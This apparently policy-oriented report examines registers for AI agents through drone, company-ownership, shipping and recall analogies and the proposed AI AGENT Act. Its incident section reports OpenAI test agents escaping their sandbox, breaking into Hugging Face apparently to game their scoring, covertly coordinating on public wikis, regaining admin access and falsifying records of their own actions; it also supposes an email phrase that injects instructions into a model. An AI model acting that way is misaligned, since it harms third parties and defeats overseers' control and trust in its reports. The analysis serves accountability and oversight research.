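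By November 2025 the FAA had recorded 453,635 commercial drones and 371,334 recreational flyers, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these figures because nobody knows how many drones Americans fly. The FAA's partners had issued 1,226,168 certificates for the safety test that recreational flyers must take, more than three times the number of registered flyers. But some certificate holders fly drones too light to need registration, and others have given up the hobby.

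Better evidence comes from Remote ID, a rule that requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio. The FAA calls it a digital licence plate. Most operators had to comply from September 2023, but those who couldn't had until March 2024 (Unmanned Airspace, *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*). ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, used sensors near airports to record more than 6,000 flights. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting.

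Those shares are rough because sensors can't count drones that send no signal. For this reason, a follow-up study with 166 sensors missed homebuilt aircraft and many racing drones (DroneXL, 2026). Its sensors worked reliably only within about a mile. The shares also leave out owners who never registered.

A drone flies just as well without broadcasting its Remote ID, and for a long time hardly anyone checked for the signal. In *Drones* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID. The FAA had no plan or date for releasing the software that would let police look up a drone's owner. By January 2026, more than two years after most operators had to start broadcasting, the software existed and the Department of Homeland Security could use it, but the Department of Justice had chosen not to take part.

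In December 2025 Rupprecht Law checked the serial numbers of 7,459 registered drones from four makers. All were in the FAA's aircraft register, not the online one that most small-drone owners use. For 4,630 of them, the entry did not show a drone with built-in Remote ID. The owner of such a drone has to add a separate broadcasting module and register its number, but only 18 owners had done so. The other 4,612 entries, or 62% of those checked, appear to break the rules. The firm picked makers it deals with daily, so the figure may not hold for other drones. Some owners may also have fitted a module but registered the wrong number, so police who pick up the broadcast can't match it to an entry.

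The firm thinks many of these owners don't know anything is wrong, because they assume the manufacturer dealt with it. It wants the FAA to check for Remote ID once, when approving a drone model for commercial work, instead of relying on thousands of buyers. The same reasoning supports making AI developers build registration into their agents, because buyers who have to find the right code and enter it in the right field will often make mistakes.

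### Company owners who stopped reporting

In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned them. The aim was to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. Filing opened in January 2024, and companies that already existed had a year to file. Filing was free, though FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 worth of time and advice on it. Owners who wilfully failed to file risked penalties of roughly $590 a day and up to two years in prison.

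FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file in the first year. By early December 2024, a month before the deadline, it had received roughly 10 million reports, less than a third of that number. Then a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide. Over the following weeks, courts lifted and restored the block and the deadline moved several times, which left companies that had ignored the law no worse off than those that had paid an accountant to comply.

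By late February 2025 no nationwide block remained, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March. But on 2 March the Treasury announced it would not penalise American citizens or domestic companies. On 21 March FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so someone who wants to hide behind a company can form one in Delaware. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners.

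The courts caused the confusion, but it was the government that ended the duty to file, and it could do so with one announcement because nothing else depended on the filings. A company that hadn't filed could still open a bank account, rent an office and sue its customers.

A separate rule, in force since 2018, requires banks to ask many corporate customers who owns them. A company that refuses doesn't get an account, so honest companies have a reason to comply however many investigators FinCEN employs. The March 2025 decision left this rule in place. Bank records can't replace a central register, because an investigator has to know which bank to ask, but the rule shows why a register of AI systems should be tied to things that operators want.

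### Where an unregistered system could be stopped

A checkpoint here is a business that an operator needs and that can refuse unregistered systems. The main candidates are large platforms, cloud companies, payment companies and sites that host models, and each can observe different things about the system.

| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it misses | Whom it might wrongly block | Main cost |
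|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large platform | The account, its requests and any credential | The model, and agents that pose as their users | People whose browsing looks automated | An entrance for agents, and staff to hear appeals |
| Cloud company | The customer, and how many chips they rent and for how long | Usually what the programs do | Students and foreign customers without accepted documents | Identity checks on customers |
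| Payment company | Who pays whom, and how much | Anything an agent does for free | People who share a card or have no bank account | Little for banks, which already check identity |
| Model-hosting site | The uploader, the file and any declared parent | What people do with the model after downloading it | Hobbyists and researchers | Automatic checks on every upload |

A platform can refuse AI agents only if it can recognise them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and alleged that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user. Software can look for signs of automation, but it sometimes mistakes people for agents. If a shop has 10 million human visits a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it turns away 10,000 visitors daily or makes them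 prove that they are human. Giving registered agents faster access is cheaper than searching for disguised ones, because honest operators then have a reason to identify themselves.

Cloud companies can easily notice anyone renting thousands of AI chips, and checking those few customers would bother almost nobody else. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. But most agents need little computing power of their own. An agent that books travel by sending requests to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can run on a server that costs a few pounds a month, and to the cloud company it looks like any small website. The company that supplies the model sees the requests and could ask for the agent's identifier, but it would then know both who runs the agent and what the agent is doing.

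Payments are the most useful place to check for fraud and large purchases. Biometric Update reports that Senator Mark Warner has also urged the Treasury to develop rules for agents in finance. But an agent that posts propaganda or harasses someone may never buy anything. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could push agents into cryptocurrency, where users don't have to identify themselves and nobody can reverse a transfer. They consider identity checks across the whole economy too onerous, and suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human tells them to use it. That would help when an ordinary commercial agent goes wrong, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from telling an agent to use cryptocurrency.

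A model-hosting site could easily refuse uploads with an empty parent field, but checking whether each entry is true would take more work. At five minutes per upload, checking 100,000 uploads a month would take moderators about 8,300 hours, or around 50 full-time staff. The site would have to compare weights automatically for most uploads and have people review disputed cases.

Several weak checks can add up. If a gang's agent has to pass a cloud company, a bank and a platform, and each catches 40% of unregistered agents independently, the chance that at least one catches it is

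$$1 - (1-0.4)^3 = 0.784$$

In practice the checks aren't independent. A gang that has stolen a real person's identity may be able to use it to pass all three, and a gang that stays off the cloud faces only two. The figure is best read as an upper limit on what three such checks could achieve, and the checks would work much better against careless operators than against determined ones.

### The AI AGENT Act

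The AI AGENT Act would legally require large platforms to act as a checkpoint. Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists it as S. 5051, referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It is not yet law and will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Warner's office published the June draft in full, and its main provisions match Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill.

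Suppose a woman in Ohio wants a start-up's agent to buy her groceries on Amazon. Under the draft, she has the right to appoint it as her "custodial user agent". She must authorise it expressly, for a limited range of tasks, and she can withdraw permission at any time. The right applies to shops, social media, personal finance, AI services and other platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

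The start-up has to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before its agent uses Amazon's interface. The FTC may let it register by declaring that it meets the terms. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't clearly require the start-up to wait for the result, so its agent could apparently shop for six months before anyone checked the declaration.

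In return, Amazon must admit the agent on the same terms as the woman and give it access equivalent to that of Amazon's own agent. It may charge for heavy use, in proportion to its costs and risks. It must also set the privacy and security standards reasonably necessary to deal with threats to the platform or users' data, and file them with the FTC for publication. If it rejects the agent under those standards, it must explain why to the start-up and the FTC. The start-up provisionally has 14 days to fix the problem, and can appeal to the FTC.

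The agent must protect the woman's data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records that she can see. It may not use her data for advertising or benefit at her expense. She can't sign these protections away. If the start-up breaks the rules, the FTC can remove it from the register or seek penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

The draft registers providers, though Senator Mark Warner's office, in its summary *AI AGENT Act*, describes the result as a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents". A firm with 40 agent products would register once, and nothing in the draft requires its entry to list models or their parent systems. The draft addresses descent between systems only by limiting delegation. An agent may pass its authority to an AI system that another company operates only if the user has specifically agreed and that system accepts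 the same duties. Sub-agents that the same company runs seem to need no separate permission.

The bill offers access in return for registration but does not require every agent to register. Agents that write code inside a company or book rooms through a small hotel's website don't need to. Even on Amazon, an agent could avoid registering by controlling the user's own browser and acting as the user, a case that Davis Wright Tremaine notes the bill doesn't address. Platforms can refuse unregistered agents but don't have to, so if they tolerate browser agents, a start-up could avoid registration and its duties altogether.

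*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), also from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a companion bill that goes further for models. The Secure AI Development Act would create a public register of frontier models on the market and require developers to submit them before release for testing led by the National Security Agency.

Registered agents would need a standard way to prove their status, so the AI AGENT Act gives NIST 180 days to identify open protocols, or to publish model standards where none exist. The protocols and standards would cover common services such as messaging and shopping. They would also cover limited credentials, proof of an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation, and records that others can audit. The timetable looks optimistic, since NIST's project on agent identity had not published its practice guide by November 2026.

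Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, questions whether anyone can enforce the duties. Developers can't yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted, and when several agents work together, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused a bad result. Loyalty is also hard to judge. If the woman's agent buys expensive organic milk, it may have misread her tastes, or the start-up may be steering her towards a partner's brand. This is a serious problem for the duty of loyalty but matters much less for the register, which can link an agent to a company without any record of the agent's reasons.

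Goodman's political criticism applies to the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, so the FTC may be less independent than the draft assumes. The FTC could cut a company off from every large platform by removing it from the register, and a president could use that power against a company that had displeased them. Approved certifiers offer some protection, because the FTC must presume that a certified company complies unless there is evidence otherwise, though the FTC also chooses the certifiers.

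Davis Wright Tremaine criticises the bill for not determining whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss if the agent misunderstands "book a good hotel in New York" and picks one that costs far more than the user expected. The bill only sets up a working group of agencies to propose ways to prevent fraud, misuse and honest mistakes from harming businesses and the government. The firm also asks how far compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. The security standards help, but a platform that has to admit thousands of outside agents takes on risks it could previously avoid by refusing them all.

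### Open models on private machines

No checkpoint detects an open model that someone has already downloaded and runs at home. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte per weight, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. If the developer later withdraws the model, the hosting site can stop new downloads but can't recall copies already downloaded.

Often it doesn't matter that a system is unregistered. A man who uses a model to summarise his own letters affects nobody else, and requiring him to register it would be pointless and unenforceable. The AI Act already exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules unless they are high-risk, are prohibited or must carry a label. If the man connects the model to his email and bank account, the email company and the bank can apply the same rules to his agent as to any other.

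Registering the release makes more sense than registering each copy. The developer makes one entry when it publishes the weights, and anyone who later offers a product built on them makes another. Some private copies will still do harm without going through a checkpoint, for instance by attacking other computers directly. Investigators then have to start from the damage, but they might at least be able to identify which release the attacker used by running the tests for undeclared parentage.

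### Operators abroad

A government can't easily fine a company with no staff or money in its territory, but it can require local businesses to refuse the company's AI agents. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign provider that sells a high-risk system in the EU must appoint a representative there, which gives regulators someone to contact and penalise. This works on companies that want European customers, but a group that gives away software from a country with no interest in enforcing European law can ignore it.

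Honest foreign operators need their registrations to be recognized abroad. An agent's identity code from China or Estonia is of no use to a shop in Ohio unless the shop can check it and has reason to trust the issuer. Countries solved this problem for cars by treaty, so a driver can take a Polish car to Spain without registering it again. That works because the countries broadly trust each other's registers.

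Shipowners may register a ship in almost any willing country, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's fleet by tonnage. Some registers have been much laxer than others, so ports began inspecting foreign ships themselves, and European and Canadian ports publish a list that ranks flags by how their ships perform. Banks and platforms could do something similar for AI agents, accepting codes from registers with a good record and asking for more proof from the rest. Most of the extra burden would fall on operators from poor countries with new registers, even if they had done nothing wrong.

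### Agents whose owner has died

Suppose a man sets up an agent to trade second-hand books and gives it an account with €2,000. It costs €40 a month to run. If he dies and nobody in his family knows about the agent, it can pay its own bills for 50 months even if it never sells another book. An agent can also be left running like this when a company closes. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about AIs that have no human principal and run themselves on poorly monitored computers.

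In most legal systems, a human agent's authority ends when the person they represent dies. An AI agent could keep acting after its owner's death unless someone has arranged for the software to detect it. A register could require the owner to confirm the entry every year and to name a second contact, who would be warned if the owner didn't reply. If neither answered, the agent's credential would expire, and banks and platforms would stop dealing with it. The owner's heirs could then take over the entry or close it.

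Only the company that hosts the agent can switch it off, and today it has little reason to, because the agent is paying its hosting bills. The law could require the host to suspend an agent once the registrar reports that nobody is responsible for it, and to keep a copy in case an owner comes forward. This would not deal with agents that run on hijacked machines or pay with their own cryptocurrency. They have no owner to warn or account to freeze, so whoever finds one has to treat it much like a computer virus.

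### Trade secrets

Companies may refuse to register if they expect rivals to read their entries. Most of the information required for registration isn't secret, since customers usually know who sells a product and what it is for. Which model the product uses is more sensitive, because a start-up may not want competitors to know that its expensive legal assistant is a lightly changed open model.

Replacing the model's name with a hash doesn't hide it. Anyone can download the open model, compute its hash and see whether the two match. The start-up can prevent this by adding a secret random number *s* to the model file *M*:

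$$c = H(s,\ M)$$

The company publishes the code *c* and gives the secret number *s* only to the registrar, so rivals can no longer test their guesses. If someone finds a fault in the open model, the registrar can combine each secret number with that model's file and warn every company whose published code matches the result. This works only for exact copies, so a company that has fine-tuned the model also has to tell the registrar, in confidence, which model it started from.

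The registrar then holds a file that thieves would like to steal, and official registers aren't always secure. *FAA Lacks Sufficient Security Controls and Contingency Planning for its DroneZone System*, from UAS Vision, reports an inspector general's audit of the US drone register. The safest precaution is not to collect weights, instructions or customers' data, because few of the register's purposes need them.

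### Small developers

A large company can give registration to its compliance department, but in a two-person firm a founder has to do it. The work also grows with the number of entries. If each entry takes three hours, a firm with 40 products spends 120 hours creating entries before it updates any of them.

The AI AGENT Act exempts small platforms but not small agent providers, and it counts a person who runs an agent solely for themselves as a provider. A programmer who builds a shopping agent for personal use would have to register with the FTC before using the official interface. The duties to keep real-time records and avoid harming the user would also apply. These requirements make little sense when the user and the provider are the same person. Certification also favours larger firms, which can more easily pay for a certificate and gain the presumption of compliance.

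The penalties could also deter honest start-ups. FTC rules allow more than $50,000 per violation, so a start-up that exposed 20,000 users' data could in theory face a penalty of more than $1 billion. A court has to consider whether the company can pay and would almost certainly order far less. But a founder may not know that, and may choose a browser agent that needs no registration over the official interface.

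Small developers need free registration with a short form, and a chance to correct errors before they are fined. An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, because two people can run a hundred thousand agents. The Corporate Transparency Act exempted large companies and left small ones to do most of the filing, and a small-business association was among the first to challenge it in court. For a register of agents, it would be better to exempt people who run agents only for themselves and require more of anyone, however small, whose agents move other people's money.

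## Using the register after something goes wrong

When an AI system does harm, somebody has to notice, find out who runs it, work out which agents took part, stop them and decide who pays. Two incidents in 2026 show how people manage without a register. OpenAI's agents caused both, and the people affected couldn't tell for certain whose agents they were.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many of its 898 tasks may be impossible; 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some left each other messages on an internal service, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

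Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

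Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

| Date in July | Event |
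|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up the main message board |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and work through them until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads its staff to suspicious activity by its own agents |
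| 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI starts shutting things down |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring and says the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. But Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model or one with public weights. It reported the attack to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker.

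OpenAI had more warning and took longer. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after it happened.

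OpenAI and Hugging Face used leftover evidence, not an AI identifier, to connect the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had gone public five days before OpenAI came forward.

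### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The news agency dpa-AFX, in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, reports that the agents had to research answers online in timed rounds and told each other on the wiki which questions might come next. The site's moderator noticed spam on 2 June. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator then spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, but the agents wrote new ones faster.

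Independent researchers found the pages in late August. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had chosen for themselves. According to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the researchers tied the agents to OpenAI because about half used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

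None of this was proof, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher" and Microsoft rents those computers to many customers. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but only after Reuters had published the story on 4 September. Reuters' sources said that company officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI described the episode as misalignment, meaning that its agents had not followed human intentions. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases and promised to publish its own framework. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU within 15 days, and the most serious within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report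 about the wiki but would not say when. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

Volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported millions of automated requests from agents it attributes to OpenAI. That traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that agents had also edited the foundation's wikis, almost always on test pages. A few edits appeared to be attempts to misuse a citation tool.

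Wikipedia already has a modest version of a register. Its rules allow bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody sought approval for these agents. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation complained about the effort needed to investigate and attribute the activity. The foundation now wants AI companies to run agents that website owners can easily identify. OpenAI replied that it was analysing the findings with the foundation, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026).

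### What a register would have changed

Most of the rules described so far would not have required an entry for these agents, because they were internal test systems. The EU database and the registers in Senator Warner's two bills are for products on the market or in use. Blycha and colleagues' scheme covers only "consequential activity", and an agent presumably doesn't engage in that until it gets out of its sealed test environment.

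The 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly comes closest, because it selects models by size and capability. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would almost certainly have exceeded a threshold set near GPT-4. But the register would have had only one entry, for the model, and none for the agents running on it.

Even if the law had gone further and required OpenAI to register its internal systems and give every test agent a credential, that would hardly have helped anyone notice the trouble. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator saw what the agents did to their systems, which is how victims usually find out. OpenAI had alerts and knew which test had set them off, but its staff misjudged how serious they were. Monitoring agents' reasoning doesn't require a register, and OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted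 its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A register could have helped the wiki's moderator most by identifying the operator. If the agents' posts had carried a signed identifier, the moderator could have looked it up on 2 June and called OpenAI that evening. Instead, the public did not learn whose agents they were until 94 days later. OpenAI would have had to add the identifier automatically at the gateway through which its agents' web traffic leaves, because the agents were trying to avoid attention and could not be relied on to attach it themselves.

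A gateway would have done less for Hugging Face. Those agents had got around OpenAI's network controls and were using other people's credentials, so a lot of their traffic would have arrived unsigned. But Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. A register that listed each large developer's servers, with an emergency phone number, would have given Hugging Face's investigators someone to call as soon as they found that name, though it is unclear when they did.

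At best, such a call could have come on 13 July and saved a week. The attack was already over by then, but on 19 July agents running on another internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's research systems. An earlier warning might have prevented that.

Identifying the agents that had taken part took much more work. OpenAI had deliberately given many test runs the same credential for its internal service, so the credential could not be used to tell which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, after the crash. To find the participants, it searched its transcripts for the message board's location and found 1,196 matching transcripts. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the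 agents in those transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, though the cases Wijk's team found were small and obvious tests.

An operator's log is trustworthy only if the agents cannot reach it. A register with an entry for every instance would have listed the tens of thousands of agents without showing which 700 attacked. Giving each test run its own credential would have helped far more, and OpenAI could have done that without a register.

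Records of which agent created which would not have explained how the attack spread, because these agents recruited one another as equals. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point taken on work that came from that agent, directly or through others, though it had not started any of them.

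A record of related models would have been most useful when OpenAI was trying to stop the agents. OpenAI began blocking the test within hours on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had only later identified. A complete list of versions and descendants might have reduced those nine days to one. An internal list could have served this purpose, but a duty to register would have given OpenAI a reason to keep it complete.

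A register entry naming OpenAI would have added nothing on liability once the company had admitted that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which is relevant to whether anyone committed a crime but not to who should pay for the clean-up. A court would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and what they did about it. An entry could help if the law required operators to add serious incidents to it promptly, because the dates would be on file before any dispute began.

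Outside investigators also need a right to see the evidence. OpenAI decided which dates and questions Wijk and colleagues could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. They praise its openness and say they disclosed in the report any redaction important to their conclusions. But David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. A registration law could give an independent investigator a legal right to access, as aviation law does after a plane crash.

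### An anonymous operator with an open model

For five days in July, Hugging Face could not rule out that its attacker was a criminal using a model with public weights. Suppose a gang downloads such a model, fine-tunes it to imitate bank staff, and runs it on servers rented under a stolen name. The gang's AI agents then persuade 400 pensioners to hand over their savings.

The pensioners and their banks notice the losses, and the police find that the agents aren't in the register. The register can still help an innocent person. If the gang's agents quoted the number of the Leeds man's booking agent, the police can check the messages for a valid signature. They won't find one, so he is probably not involved. Without that check, he might have to hand over his computer.

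Investigators could also try to identify the model. If an agent is still answering messages, they can ask it test questions and compare its mistakes with those of known open models. But if 50,000 people have downloaded the model, a perfect match still leaves 50,000 suspects, and some of them will have passed copies on. The match is more useful for defence, because the developer may know of weaknesses that help banks recognise the model's output.

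The police have to trace the money and the server rental to find the gang, as in any fraud. They can seize the servers and freeze the accounts, but there is no credential to revoke, and the gang may have kept a copy of the model at home. If the victims sue the developer of the open model because the gang can't pay, the register entry for the model's release might show what the developer had tested and what warnings it gave. The legislature should decide whether a developer is liable for what strangers do with its model.

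### A fault in a base model

A register is much better suited to dealing with a fault in a widely used model. Suppose the developer of an open model discovers that a certain phrase in an incoming email makes the model forward the user's other emails to the sender. Companies have built 20,000 systems on the model, under their own brands. The developer needs to quickly reach the people who run those systems, because attackers will start using the phrase once they hear of it, but nobody needs to identify a culprit.

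Car recalls work this way. Every car has a 17-character identification number, so the manufacturer can tell which cars contain a faulty part. In the United States, it must then write to the registered owners, whose names and addresses come from state registration records. Even so, the country's road safety agency, NHTSA, has estimated that on average about three quarters of recalled cars are repaired. Carmakers replaced more than four fifths of some 67 million inflators in Takata's air bags, which have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, but this took years of letters, phone calls and home visits.

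Almost every car on the road is in the register, so most of the shortfall comes from owners who get the letter and do nothing, or who have moved or bought the car second-hand. Far more owners comply when ignoring a recall has consequences. In Germany, local authorities can take a car off the road if its owner ignores a mandatory recall. Volkswagen's recall of about 2.5 million diesel cars there, to replace software used to cheat emissions tests, reached more than 95% of them.

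Medical devices show why an identifier needs to be linked to the user. Since 2013 the FDA has been phasing in a device code with two parts, one for the model and one for the batch or individual unit. The public database lists models but not patients, so a hospital can use the code to find people with a faulty implant only if it recorded the code in each patient's notes. Makers of some high-risk implants must also track patients themselves.

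Completion rates for devices are harder to compare, because the FDA closes a recall when the company has made all reasonable efforts, even if it has not found every unit. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011, before the codes, that companies in many of the most serious recalls could not locate some devices or their users. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, many for use at home. Nine months later the FDA ordered the company to do more to notify patients, because many still had not heard about the recall.

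The equivalent for AI is an agent whose entry doesn't name its model, run by an operator who doesn't know which model is inside.

### How far a recall would reach

Suppose that 80% of the 20,000 systems are in the register, 90% of those entries are current, and 70% of the operators who receive the warning act on it. The recall then fixes

$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.504$$

or about half. That is 10,080 systems, which leaves 9,920 with the fault. The three percentages are invented, but the car figures suggest that 70% is a reasonable guess for the last one where owners have to act for themselves. Improving one step at a time gives these results:

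| Change | Share of systems fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every system is registered | 63% |
| Every entry is current | 56% |
| Every operator who gets the warning acts | 72% |

Fixing 90% of the systems would require each of the three rates to be about 96.5%. If errors in parentage also stop about one warning in ten, as in the earlier example with two links, the share of systems fixed falls from 50% to about 45%.

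A count of fixed systems may understate what a recall achieves. If the 100 largest products serve 90% of users and all of their operators act, those users are protected. If the other 10% of users are spread evenly among the remaining systems and half of those systems get fixed, the recall protects 95% of users in total. The count may also overstate what the recall achieves, since operators who never registered may be the least likely to notice an attack.

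AI systems can be easier to fix than cars because the owner often doesn't have to do anything. A developer that hosts the model can replace it for everyone at once, which raises the 70% to nearly 100%. Carmakers can already fix some faults this way, as Tesla did when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them new software. If operators have downloaded the weights, each one has to install the repaired model, and a fine-tuned version may need to be retrained first.

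The registrar could push slow operators to act by letting their agents' credentials expire. For an agent that reads email, two days' notice might be enough. For software that sorts emergency patients, switching it off could do more harm than the fault, so the hospital would need time to arrange a replacement. The registrar would also have to keep the fault's details confidential at first, because a public warning that contained the phrase would let attackers use it on the other 9,920 systems.

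### Trials of agent identification

There is little direct evidence that any of this works. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in 2025 that it was too early to judge such frameworks. Since then, nobody appears to have published a trial measuring whether identifiers help victims find an operator sooner. NIST's example systems, the pilots of China's standard and the simulation of Blycha and colleagues' design could each provide some evidence, but there are no reported results from any of them.

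The closest thing to a test is the work at OpenAI, where investigators traced most messages to individual agents. They had over a thousand full transcripts, the cooperation of OpenAI's staff and roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and it made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. If each agent had had its own signed identifier, much of that tracing would have been a simple search. Wikimedia, which lacked the investigators' access, could say only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's.

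A proper trial would not be difficult. A few AI companies could send harmless test agents to websites that had agreed to take part, giving signed identifiers to only half the agents, and time how long each site's staff took to reach the right person at the right company. Some agents should carry copied identifiers, to measure how often staff blame the wrong company. A registrar could test recalls with even less effort by sending a practice warning to 1,000 operators and counting how many respond within a week.
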